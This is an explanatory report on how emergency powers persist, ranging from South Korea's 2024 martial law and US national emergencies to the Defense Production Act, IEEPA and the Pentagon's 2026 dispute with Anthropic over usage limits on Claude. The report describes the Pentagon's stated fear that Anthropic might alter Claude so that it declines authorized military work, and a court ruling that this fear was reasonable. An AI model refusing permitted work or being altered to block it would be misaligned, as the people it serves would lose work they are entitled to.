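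Removing Yoon took much longer. Impeachment needed 200 votes, and the first attempt failed on December 7 because nearly all of his party's members stayed away. A week later 204 members voted to impeach him, including at least twelve from his party. The Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office on April 4, 2025. In February 2026 a Seoul court convicted him of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison.

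The vote on the first night succeeded partly because the opposition already had a majority. The other 172 votes would have been enough without the eighteen from Yoon's party. His party boycotted the impeachment vote on December 7, which suggests that if it had held most of the seats, the Assembly might never have demanded an end to martial law.

Hesitation in the army and police also helped the Assembly. The special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, later testified that Yoon had told him to drag members out before enough had gathered to vote, and that he had not obeyed. Another officer, Cho Sung-hyun, testified that he told reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge. Many South Koreans remembered the last period of martial law, when soldiers killed large numbers of civilians in Gwangju in 1980, and courts had later convicted the generals responsible. In its ruling against Yoon, the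 Constitutional Court credited the citizens who resisted and the soldiers and police who carried out their duties passively.

### When do the checks work?

The effect of a delay depends on whether the measure stays in force in the meantime. In 2022 Joe Biden tried to use an emergency power to cancel student debt, and the Supreme Court blocked the plan ten months later, but lower courts had frozen it before the government canceled any debt. The tariffs stayed in force, although the government could refund the money. A late ruling could not give back the years that people spent in the camps or at Guantánamo, though it may discourage the next president from doing the same thing.

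Legislatures can act within hours if their members can meet, but a government with soldiers can try to keep them from meeting. The South Korean members got in because the police closed the gates too late and incompletely. Secure remote voting could make a legislature harder to shut out, but the government could then target the communications network.

The number of votes needed matters as much as speed. In South Korea, 151 of the National Assembly's 300 members could end martial law. In the US, the president can veto a resolution ending an emergency, and Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override the veto. It usually cannot reach that threshold unless many members of the president's own party vote against him, and it failed to do so over Trump's border wall emergency.

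Courts and legislatures also depend on other people to act on their decisions. Truman chose to obey the Supreme Court and returned the steel mills, while Lincoln's army ignored Chief Justice Taney in the Merryman case. The South Korean vote would have had much less effect if the soldiers inside the building had arrested the members who cast it. Yoon needed hundreds of people to carry out his orders that night, and enough of them delayed, refused or did as little as they could.

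## Do emergency powers end when the emergency does?

South Korea's martial law ended within six hours because the constitution let a majority of legislators end it. States of emergency tend to last much longer when nobody has to decide whether to continue them. Franklin Roosevelt declared a national emergency in March 1933, during a run on American banks, and it was still legally in force forty years later.

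### What the Senate found in 1973

In January 1973 the US Senate's Special Committee on the Termination of the National Emergency began studying how to end an emergency that Harry Truman had declared in 1950, during the Korean War. It soon found three more still in force: Roosevelt's banking emergency, and two that Richard Nixon had declared over a postal strike in 1970 and over trade and currency problems in 1971. According to the committee's *Summary of Emergency Power Statutes* (1973), the four declarations gave force to 470 provisions of federal law, which let a president seize property, control transport and communications, and restrict travel, among other things.

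Nobody in the government had a complete list of these laws. To compile one, the committee's staff searched the Air Force's computer tapes of the US legal code for words such as "invasion" and "insurrection," then sorted several thousand results by hand. The final report of the Senate Special Committee on National Emergencies and Delegated Emergency Powers (1976), the same committee under a later name, describes how far the use of some of the laws had moved from their original purpose. Congress passed one in 1861 so that cavalry in the West could buy feed for their horses while Congress was away. Later presidents used it to pay for marines in Lebanon in 1958 and troops in Southeast Asia.

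The committee blamed Congress more than the presidents. Legislators had rushed through most of the important emergency laws, which the executive had drafted. The two chambers together debated the economic measures of 1933 for eight hours, with one copy of the bill on the floor. Most of the laws had no end date, partly because hardly anyone expected the emergencies to last.

Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act (NEA) in 1976, after the House had approved its version by 388 votes to 5. After a two-year delay, the act ended the powers that rested on the four old emergencies. It also required presidents to renew any new emergency every year.

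### Why powers persist

Before the National Emergencies Act (NEA), an emergency continued until someone acted to end it. Under the NEA, it lapses unless the president renews it each year, but presidents still have much of the same incentive to keep it going. Renewing a terrorism emergency without good reason takes only a short published notice that few people read, whereas a president who ends one will take the blame if an attack follows.

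Agencies also come to rely on emergency powers. The Senate committee had planned no exceptions to its bill, but it learned that many departments "had come to depend on these laws for their day-to-day operations." The Senate exempted six statutes, and the House exempted more. The House also doubled the delay before the powers expired, from one year to two, so that agencies could ask Congress for permanent versions.

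Individuals can also have a stake in emergencies continuing. Nixon describes the case of Nick Feliciano, an air traffic controller whom the Coast Guard called up as a reservist. A statute entitles federal employees who serve during a national emergency to extra pay, and Feliciano claimed it even though his service might have had nothing to do with any particular emergency. The government's lawyer told the Supreme Court that Congress had presumably known there would probably always be an emergency. In April 2025 the Court ruled five to four for Feliciano, so some federal workers' pay now depends on at least one emergency being in force.

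Producers defend the benefits they gain in a crisis. In 1954 Congress began subsidizing wool, partly because the military needed it for uniforms. The Pentagon took wool off its list of strategic materials in 1960, but ranchers kept the payments until the mid-1990s, and Congress revived them in 2002.

An emergency also leaves behind equipment, trained staff and working methods. After September 11, the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk on the president's authority. The program later ran under orders from a secret court until Congress ended it in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden exposed it. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the University of Chicago Law Review, considers how terrorism might lead a democracy to decline. It tentatively puts less weight on emergency powers than on the security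 apparatus governments build in response and on the damage to democratic politics.

Governments sometimes end an emergency by copying its powers into ordinary law, but they can also declare an emergency to keep powers that ordinary law no longer gives them. In August 2001, George W. Bush declared an emergency so the government could keep controlling sensitive exports after the export statute expired. Congress passed a new export control law in 2018, but the emergency continued and was last renewed in August 2025, according to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026).

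### Higgs's ratchet and the objections to it

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs gave the best-known account of why crises leave governments larger. He described a "ratchet effect," in which government power grows during a crisis and only partly shrinks afterwards.

In Higgs's account, frightened people demand action, and officials take on new powers to act. Officials also hide much of the cost by giving orders instead of raising taxes. Drafting soldiers at low pay, for example, makes a war look cheaper than hiring them would. When the crisis ends, the government drops many of its controls but keeps some agencies, statutes and favorable court rulings. People have also grown used to a more active government, so they accept more intervention in the next crisis. Higgs cared mainly about how much authority a government has, which may not show in its budget.

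Emergency powers can outlast the emergency they were written for. After the First World War, Woodrow Wilson gave up his wartime powers and asked Congress to repeal the emergency statutes. According to the Senate Special Committee on the Termination of the National Emergency, only a food-control measure and the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 survived. The act's drafters had meant it only for wartime, but Franklin Roosevelt used it to close the country's banks during the 1933 banking emergency. The House approved his banking bill after 38 minutes of debate. Lyndon Johnson relied on the same act in 1968 to limit American companies' investments abroad.

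Federal finances in the Second World War show why Higgs looked beyond spending. Federal spending rose from about 10% of the economy in 1940 to more than 40% in 1944, then fell to between 11% and 12% by 1948. But the number of Americans who paid income tax had grown from about 4 million in 1939 to more than 40 million in 1945, and employers, who began deducting the tax from wages in 1943, still do so today.

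One objection is that governments also grow without crises. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still built one of the largest governments in the world relative to its economy. The United States created Medicare and Medicaid, its main public health insurance programs, in 1965, during an economic boom. Crises also do not always make government grow. In the depression of the 1890s, Grover Cleveland's administration resisted calls to intervene, which Higgs himself attributes to the beliefs of the time. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to test, because either growth or restraint can be explained by whether beliefs had changed.

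Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule object that if wars ratcheted civil liberties down, Americans would have had fewer of them after each war. Instead, courts protected political speech far better in 2000 than in 1917, when the government could imprison people for criticizing the draft. The law professor Mark Tushnet suggests that societies learn from their mistakes. The government prosecuted critics in the First World War and detained Japanese Americans in the Second, but after September 11 it did neither on anything like that scale.

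These objections refute the idea that every crisis permanently enlarges government. They are much weaker against the narrower claim that particular powers outlast the emergency and governments use them for new purposes, as happened with the 1917 act.

### How long do American emergencies last now?

The Brennan Center lists 91 declarations under the National Emergencies Act (NEA), from November 1979 to January 2026. In late June 2026, 47 of them were clearly in force, because a president had declared or renewed them within the past year. The status of another ten was unclear, because they had no recorded end but had not been declared or renewed in that year. About half of the 47 were more than 11 years old.

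The oldest US national emergency still in force dates from November 1979. Jimmy Carter declared it ten days after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran, and used it to freeze the Iranian government's assets. The hostages came home in January 1981, but the latest recorded renewal was in November 2025, 46 years after the declaration. Another emergency, declared in 2003, protected a development fund for Iraq. Barack Obama ended that protection in 2014 but left the emergency in place, and it was still in force in 2026.

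The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* points out that the NEA's drafters did not expect presidents simply to renew old emergencies each year. Renewals are now so routine that an emergency over Iran's oil industry technically lapsed for two months in 2018 before Donald Trump's administration published the next notice.

The length of these emergencies makes the situation look worse than it is. Of the 24 that have lasted more than ten years, 22 rely at least partly on IEEPA, mostly for sanctions against foreign governments, armed groups and individuals. Goitein explains that presidents have treated IEEPA as a general sanctions law since Congress passed it, and Congress has largely accepted this. To keep these sanctions in place, a president has to keep the emergency open, whether or not anyone thinks there is a crisis.

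Sanctions emergencies end when policy changes. The emergency over South Africa lasted from 1985 to 1991, and the one over Panama lasted two years. In all, 34 of the 91 declarations have a recorded end, although presidents replaced several of those with similar ones. A few domestic emergencies were short. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, George W. Bush suspended wage rules for construction workers in the damaged area and restored them eight weeks later.

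A president can also revive an emergency that a predecessor ended. Joe Biden ended Trump's border emergency on his first day in office in January 2021, and Trump reinstated it on his first day back in January 2025. A New York Times analysis in The Spokesman-Review found that presidents declared about seven emergencies per four-year term between 1981 and January 2025. Trump declared eleven in the first year or so of his second term.

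The most consequential power left over from September 11 is not governed by the NEA. Three days after the attacks, Congress authorized the president to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against anyone he determined had carried out or aided them, or had sheltered those responsible. The authorization has no end date and names no country or group. Successive administrations read it to cover forces associated with al-Qaeda and, from 2014, the Islamic State, which had broken with al-Qaeda and was fighting it. They cited it to justify operations in more than a dozen countries. In December 2025 Congress repealed its 1991 and 2002 authorizations for war against Iraq, which had little remaining use, but kept the 2001 authorization, which the military still relied on.

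### Egypt, France and India

Egypt spent most of the half century after 1967 under emergency law. The government lifted one long emergency in 1980 but declared another in October 1981, after soldiers assassinated President Anwar Sadat. His successor, Hosni Mubarak, had parliament renew it for as long as he ruled. Police could hold people without charge, and special courts could try them without a normal right of appeal. Mass protests drove Mubarak from office in 2011, but the emergency did not expire until May 2012, after more than thirty years.

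Egypt's 2014 constitution limits a state of emergency to three months, with one three-month extension. President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi declared one in April 2017 after bombings at two churches. Whenever the six months ran out, his government waited briefly and declared a new one. He stopped this practice in October 2021, but within about a week parliament had approved changes to ordinary laws that gave the president similar powers over security and let military courts continue to try civilians accused of attacking public facilities.

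France's emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 lasted almost two years, and parliament extended it six times. Officials could order searches of homes and put people under house arrest without first asking a judge. They carried out more than 4,000 searches, mostly in the early months. They also used the powers for purposes other than fighting terrorism, putting about two dozen climate activists under house arrest before the Paris climate summit.

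The French government let the state of emergency end on November 1, 2017, two days after the president signed a counterterrorism statute that kept weaker versions of the main emergency powers. Officials now needed a judge's permission to search a home, and they could confine a suspect to a town but no longer to a house. Parliament gave these provisions an expiry date, extended it, and made them permanent in 2021.

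India's best-known emergency began in June 1975, two weeks after a court found Prime Minister Indira Gandhi guilty of electoral malpractice and voided her election to parliament. At her request, the president signed the declaration before the cabinet had met. Her government arrested more than 100,000 people, held many of them without trial, and censored the press. The Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that detainees could not ask a judge to release them.

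In January 1977 Gandhi called an election, apparently expecting to win. She lost in March and ended the emergency before leaving office. The new government amended the constitution to make it harder to declare another emergency. The cabinet must now request one in writing, both houses must approve it within a month by a two-thirds vote, and the lower house can end it by a simple majority. But Gandhi returned to power in 1980, and that year parliament passed an ordinary law that again allowed detention without trial, for up to a year.

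### Powers that governments gave back

During the American Civil War, Lincoln used some of the widest powers any president has used, and most of them ended soon after the war did. Andrew Johnson restored habeas corpus in most of the loyal states in December 1865. The army shrank from about a million men in the spring of 1865 to fewer than 60,000 by the end of 1866. Congress let the wartime income tax lapse in 1872. Military commanders still governed much of the South for several years, but under laws that Congress had passed over Johnson's veto. The presidency was weaker after the war than under Lincoln, and in 1868 the Senate came within one vote of removing Johnson from office.

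American price controls in the Second World War reached almost every household, and nearly all of them ended within about fifteen months of Japan's surrender. The law behind them expired at the end of June 1946, after Truman vetoed an extension that he thought was too weak. Prices jumped, and Congress restored weaker controls in July. Ranchers kept cattle off the market until butchers ran out of meat, and Truman lifted the controls on meat in October. Days after his party lost both chambers of Congress in November, he ended nearly all the remaining controls. The main exception was rent control, which sitting tenants had good reason to defend. Some apartments in New York City are still under rules that descend from it.

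The Covid-19 pandemic is the largest recent test, since 99 governments declared states of emergency in the first wave alone. Most of those emergencies are over. Governments reopened schools, shops and borders, and China abandoned its lockdowns in December 2022 after protests and a surge in infections. Lockdowns were expensive and affected nearly everyone, so few leaders wanted to keep them once the danger had fallen.

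Measures that affected fewer voters lasted longer. In March 2020 the US government began using a public health law to turn migrants away at the border without hearing their asylum claims. It did so more than two million times before the policy ended in May 2023, long after most Americans had returned to normal life. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective*, Hungary had successive and sometimes overlapping emergencies from 2015 on, over migration, then the pandemic, then the war in Ukraine. These emergencies often gave the government powers unrelated to the crisis it cited.

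### Do states of emergency damage democracy?

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) examined 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to decline while a state of emergency was in force.

The two researchers measured democratic decline using data from V-Dem, a project that asks more than 3,000 experts to rate countries' political systems. *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019) explains how they matched 54 episodes of substantial decline with records of declared emergencies and allowed for other influences such as economic development and inequality. When a decline coincided with an emergency, democracy went on to collapse in 86% of cases.

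The 75% is a relative increase. If a democracy had a 4% chance of declining in an ordinary year, an emergency would raise that chance to 7%, so most emergencies would still pass without a decline. The estimate is somewhat unstable, since it was 59% in an earlier version of the paper.

The main weakness of the evidence that emergencies cause democratic decline is that governments already in decline may declare more of them. Suppose that 80 of 100 democracies are healthy, with a 2% risk of decline, and 20 are in trouble, with a 20% risk. A tenth of the healthy ones and half of the troubled ones declare an emergency. The 18 countries with an emergency will then have an average risk of 12%, against about 4% for the other 82, even if emergencies do no harm. Statistical controls help only if they measure what puts a country in trouble, and economic data may miss a leader's plan to stay in power.

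In *When Democracy has a Fever*, Lührmann and Rooney (2019) compared an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and may also make it worse. There is some evidence that emergencies and democratic decline share causes. In *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018) found that governments are more likely to declare emergencies over political turmoil during an economic crisis. Such a crisis can weaken a democracy by itself.

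Turkey's case suggests that an emergency can be a symptom of democratic decline and also make it worse. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan had been tightening his control of the courts and the press for years before the failed coup of July 2016. Under the emergency that followed, his government dismissed more than 140,000 people from their jobs and closed 1,500 civil society groups. In 2017, with the emergency still in force, voters narrowly approved a new constitution that moved power from parliament to the president. Erdoğan ended the emergency in 2018, but by then he could issue many decrees under the ordinary constitution. The Israel Democracy Institute studied Turkey and four other countries and concluded that emergencies speed up a decline already under way. It chose only countries where democracy had declined, so its study cannot show how often emergencies do this. The institute also notes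 that many democracies come through emergencies intact.

Bjørnskov and Voigt later tried to avoid the problem by studying natural disasters, since a government cannot cause an earthquake to gain power. They scored each country's constitutional rules for emergencies on six features. Three concern how easily a government can declare an emergency, and three the powers it gains, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property or censoring the media. They then compared disasters in 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, allowing for the number of people affected, national income and other differences.

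Disasters killed more people where the constitution gave the executive more emergency powers, and the power to suspend rights accounted for most of the difference. In severe disasters, governments with more of these powers also committed more abuses such as torture and political imprisonment. Whether a government declared an emergency made no detectable difference.

That last result makes it harder to blame the powers themselves, since a government normally has to declare an emergency before using them. Although disasters may strike at random, countries that give their leaders sweeping emergency powers may also differ in other ways that affect the death toll, such as having worse hospitals, weaker courts or more brutal police. The study gives good reason to doubt that such powers save lives, but weaker reason to think that they cause deaths.

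Governments usually abuse emergency powers without breaking the law. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) classified 115 of 853 emergency declarations, about 13%, as unlawful and found that autocracies were more likely than democracies to violate their constitutions. Egypt's parliament approved every renewal of Mubarak's state of emergency.

### Which powers lapse and which stay?

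| Power | How long it lasted | What ended it | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of habeas corpus in the US Civil War | 4 to 5 years | Victory, then presidential orders | Military rule in the South for several years, under Congress |
| US price controls in the Second World War | About 4½ years | An expiry date, shortages and a lost election | Rent control in some cities |
| India's emergency of 1975 | 21 months | A lost election | Stricter rules for emergencies, but detention without trial from 1980 |
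| France's emergency of 2015 | Almost 2 years | A replacement statute | Weaker powers to search homes and restrict movement |
| Egypt's emergency of 1981 | More than 30 years | Expiry, a year after a revolution | Further emergencies, then permanent laws |
| US freeze on Iranian government assets | 46 years at its renewal in 2025 | Nothing yet | The emergency itself |

Emergency powers tend to lapse when they obviously burden most voters, as rationing and lockdowns do, or when they depend on a huge workforce that wants to go home, such as the Union army. An election can end a power even when the leader wants to keep it, if the leader holds the election and accepts the result.

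Emergency powers tend to last when they are easy to maintain and are used mainly against foreigners, suspects or unpopular minorities. Secrecy helps, because people cannot object to a program they don't know about. Powers are also more likely to last if they are useful for a new purpose, which gives the next leader a reason to keep them. Surveillance and sanctions have most of these features, while price controls have almost none. The severity of the original crisis seems to matter less, since the Civil War left presidents with fewer lasting powers than the Tehran hostage crisis did.

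Even when an emergency power lapses, a government can revive it more easily than it could create a new one. The United States ended price controls in 1946, restored them during the Korean War, and ended them again in 1953. They returned in peacetime in 1971, when Nixon froze wages and prices for 90 days under a law Congress had passed the year before.

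## Which emergency powers can already be used on AI?

To take charge of AI in a crisis, a president would have to start with powers Congress wrote for steel, radio and foreign bank accounts. Joe Biden used two of them on AI in 2023. In February 2026, Donald Trump's defense secretary threatened to use a stronger one against an AI company.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950, during the Korean War. It gives presidents many of the tools that the War Production Board used in 1942. They can use it without declaring an emergency, as long as they decide that a step promotes "the national defense," a phrase whose meaning Congress has repeatedly widened. Government guidance now treats terrorism, cyberattacks and pandemics as reasons to use the act, according to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the Institute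 for Law & AI. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) calls the law "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention" that both parties have used to subsidize favored industries.

Title I contains the act's strongest powers, including the priority order, which works like the War Production Board's ratings. Suppose a chipmaker can deliver 100,000 processors next month and has already sold them all. If the Pentagon places a priority order for 30,000, the other customers have to share the remaining 70,000. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains that for an AI model, the government would simply go to the front of the queue for a product anyone can buy. Agencies already use priority orders regularly, including for software.

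Title I also lets a president make a company accept a contract, and lets him "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks defense requires. The government used the allocation power to ration metals in the Korean War, but hardly used it again until April 2020, when the Federal Emergency Management Agency restricted exports of masks and gloves.

Officials could turn allocation into a rough licensing system for AI by giving scarce chips only to companies that met safety requirements, or by ordering the other companies to prioritize different work over training powerful models. The memorandum called this unlikely because officials had mostly used the act to increase production, even in the pandemic, and nobody had yet tried to use it to hold an industry back.

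Title VII lets the government demand information, and Biden relied on it when he first applied the DPA to AI. His executive order of October 2023 covered companies training models with more than 10^26 computing operations, more than any model was thought to have used by then. The companies had to report on the training, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), how the weights were protected, and tests in which people tried to make the model do harm. The Commerce Department had begun requiring these reports by late January 2024.

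Critics replied that a law about production could not support restrictions, and that AI was not an emergency. Neither argument is strong, since the order stopped nobody from building anything and the DPA does not require an emergency. A better objection is that the government had mostly used this power for one-time surveys of an industry, while the reporting Biden's order required had no end date. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, before any court had ruled on it.

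Another part of Title VII protects companies from antitrust suits when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the president has approved. Competing AI companies could use it to slow AI down by agreeing on a pause or on a limit to the size of training runs. Without this protection, they might avoid such agreements for fear of prosecution.

### Foreign transactions under IEEPA

An emergency under IEEPA must concern an unusual threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. In August 2023 Biden declared one over China's progress in advanced chips, quantum computing and AI, all of which have military uses. Treasury rules that took effect in January 2025 ban some American investments in Chinese companies working on these technologies and require investors to report others. Congress wrote similar restrictions into ordinary law in December 2025, so restrictions of this kind no longer depend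 on a president renewing the emergency.

The reporting order of October 2023 also drew on IEEPA. It required the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies report any foreign customer who used their computers to train a large AI model. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finished it when Trump revoked the order.

IEEPA reaches an American AI company only through its foreign customers, investors and suppliers. That is still a broad power, because the leading companies sell their models around the world. But Congress exempted "information or informational materials," and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they stopped Trump from using IEEPA to ban the Chinese-owned app TikTok. A company that wanted to publish its model's weights would probably argue that they are information too. The Supreme Court's 2026 tariff ruling is another reason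 not to read the statute broadly.

A president may not need IEEPA to restrict sales abroad. Under ordinary export law, the Commerce Department can notify a company by letter that a product now needs a license. In August 2022, it used such a letter to stop Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China, with no public rulemaking beforehand.

### Communications and electricity

The Communications Act of 1934 lets a president close or take over radio stations during a war, a disaster or another national emergency that he has proclaimed. He can do the same with wire communications only if he proclaims a war or a threat of one. In either case the government must compensate the owners. Franklin Roosevelt used the act after Pearl Harbor to put radio stations under a government board.

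A president might try to use the wire provision to disconnect a data center, but Congress wrote it for telephones and telegraphs, and no court has decided whether it covers the internet. The Institute for Law & AI memorandum ranks a neighboring provision among the less promising ways to oversee AI. No president is known to have used either provision for that purpose.

Emergency powers over energy matter for AI because training and running large models takes so much electricity. Trump declared a national energy emergency on January 20, 2025. The order does not name AI, but it warns of high demand for energy "to power the next generation of technology." The next day, he appeared with the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank as they announced Stargate, a plan to build AI data centers. He said he would use emergency declarations to help get it built. An order in April 2025 named AI data centers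 as a cause of rising demand. In August 2026, he declared another emergency, over the power grid.

The April order also told the energy secretary to make more use of a 1935 law that lets the government direct power generation and delivery during an emergency. The government can use this law without a declaration under the National Emergencies Act (NEA). The Energy Department has used it repeatedly to keep coal plants open past their planned closing dates. During a winter storm in January 2026, the department also used it to let the Texas grid operator call on backup generators at data centers.

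Most of these energy measures have helped AI companies by increasing the supply of electricity. But in a severe shortage, the same officials could influence whose computers keep running.

### The Pentagon's demand and the DPA threat

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon forbade two uses: mass surveillance of Americans, and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these terms did not worry the Pentagon at first. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance while the terms were in force, and in July 2025 it gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

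That fall the Pentagon asked for a new contract allowing "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Congress had written surveillance law without AI in mind, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough to be used in combat without human control. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include "any lawful use" language.

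The Pentagon mainly objected that a supplier should not decide what the military may do. Emil Michael, the undersecretary who led the negotiations, later told the court that Anthropic had offered to allow exceptions to its limits, but only if the military called the company in real time to ask for each one. An officer in the middle of an operation could hardly accept that condition. Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular operation, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

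On February 24 Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Hegseth said that if Amodei refused, the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military's contractors. It might instead use the DPA to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

### What could the DPA have forced Anthropic to do?

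Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued the day after the meeting that the answer depended on which of two demands the government made.

The government could have demanded the same model without the contractual limits, arguing that this changed only the terms of sale and that the president may allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic would have argued that the limits were part of what it sold, and that Claude without them was a product it didn't offer to anyone. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power gave the government a slight advantage. Evidence that later came out in court would have helped the government, because it showed that the limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms.

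The government could instead have demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to stop declining certain tasks. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the DPA does not clearly let a president make a company produce something it does not already sell. The regulations normally allow a company to reject such an order. The government's best reply would have been that the act defines "services" to include the development of critical technology. Courts might also have asked whether forced retraining violates free speech, if training a model involves choices about what it should express.

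The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A judge in New York refused to compel Apple, partly because Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The FBI was relying on a much vaguer law than the Defense Production Act (DPA), so Anthropic's position would have been weaker than Apple's.

Hegseth's threat could be useful even if he lost all of these arguments. Someone who willfully disobeys a DPA order can face up to a year in prison, so a company would probably comply under protest and ask a judge for quick relief. Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, who has written that "sometimes the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage." A similar threat worked for Bernard Baruch against the carmakers in 1918, but it failed against Anthropic.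 Other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and it is hard to know how much fear of the government influenced them.

### The "supply chain risk" label and the courts

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump posted an order on social media for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out. Hegseth then declared in a post that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Several agencies cut off access to Claude the same day.

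Hegseth therefore chose the label over the DPA. The two threats had always been hard to reconcile, since using the DPA would have implied that the country needed a model that the label marked as dangerous. Michael wrote the four-page justification the following Monday, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on Tuesday. On Wednesday, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

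Both statutes behind the label are rules about what the government buys, not emergency powers. Congress passed the older one in 2010 to keep hostile foreign powers and terrorists from sabotaging military computer systems. It requires the secretary to find in writing that no milder measure is reasonably available, and to notify Congress.

Because the Pentagon relied on two statutes, Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, and the courts have disagreed.

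In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures within weeks. On August 27 she ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had broken the 2010 law. That law did not allow Hegseth to forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated business. The government first argued that the company might switch Claude off during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, the government argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. Lin noted that the Pentagon tests every new version before using it.

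Her ruling left the Pentagon free to buy its AI elsewhere. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had no authority to tell agencies to stop using its products, because the company had not done enough to prove it. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

An appeals court in Washington handled the designation under a 2018 law on supply chain security. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the judges expected Anthropic to suffer some irreparable harm. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they gave more weight to keeping judges out of the military's choice of AI suppliers during an active conflict.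 The Pentagon reviewed the designation and reaffirmed it in June (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*).

Lin's ruling did not cover this second designation, which was made under the 2018 law. That explains why Michael announced a week later that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk," as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* reported.

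On September 25 the Washington court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to keep it from doing authorized work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fit the law's definition of a risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree because it had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November.

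The two courts disagreed largely about how far to trust the Pentagon's stated security concerns. Lin examined the timing and the emails and concluded that the security argument was a pretext. Katsas left it to the defense secretary to weigh the risks of a new technology. If his view prevails, a defense secretary will be able to exclude an AI company that refuses the military's terms, even if the president has not declared an emergency.

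### Does the president already have enough power?

In September 2026, Trump dismissed calls for new AI rules, writing that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). Days later, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reported that Trump thought the Defense Production Act (DPA) and existing national security laws were enough to deal with threats from AI. Experts warned in the same article that nobody had tested these laws on the most advanced models.

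Trump is right that he could do a great deal quickly, but that doesn't mean he could establish lasting control. The Institute for Law & AI memorandum gives "no" as its short answer to whether a president could use existing law to track and license advanced AI chips and the training and release of powerful models.

The DPA may also lapse. Its last long renewal ran until September 2025, and Congress has since extended it for shorter periods. When Phillips wrote, it was due to expire in December 2026. Without another extension, the government would lose the power to issue priority orders, allocate resources and demand information, although the antitrust protection for voluntary agreements would continue.

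The Defense Production Act has lapsed before, from October 1990 to August 1991, which included the whole Gulf War. George H. W. Bush still gave military orders priority by using older statutes, including the 1948 draft law. A lapse would therefore weaken a president's control over civilian AI more than it would weaken the Pentagon's ability to buy AI.

### China and Britain

Chinese officials need emergency powers less, because ordinary rules already give them control that an American president would have to claim in a crisis. Since 2023, for example, companies have had to register most public chatbots with regulators, who assess them before release.

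China has also begun to plan for AI emergencies. In February 2025 the government published a revised national emergency plan that lists AI security alongside dangers such as epidemics and cyberattacks. The plan sorts emergencies into four levels of severity, which determine how senior the officials in charge should be. A revised emergency law, in force since November 2024, lets even county governments requisition equipment and buildings from companies. Under the cybersecurity law, China's cabinet can approve temporary network restrictions in a particular region. Before that law existed, the government cut off most internet access in Xinjiang for about ten months after riots in 2009.

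None of these measures requires a formal state of emergency, which China did not declare even during the pandemic. A Chinese AI company also could not expect to hold off the government in court for months, as Anthropic did in California.

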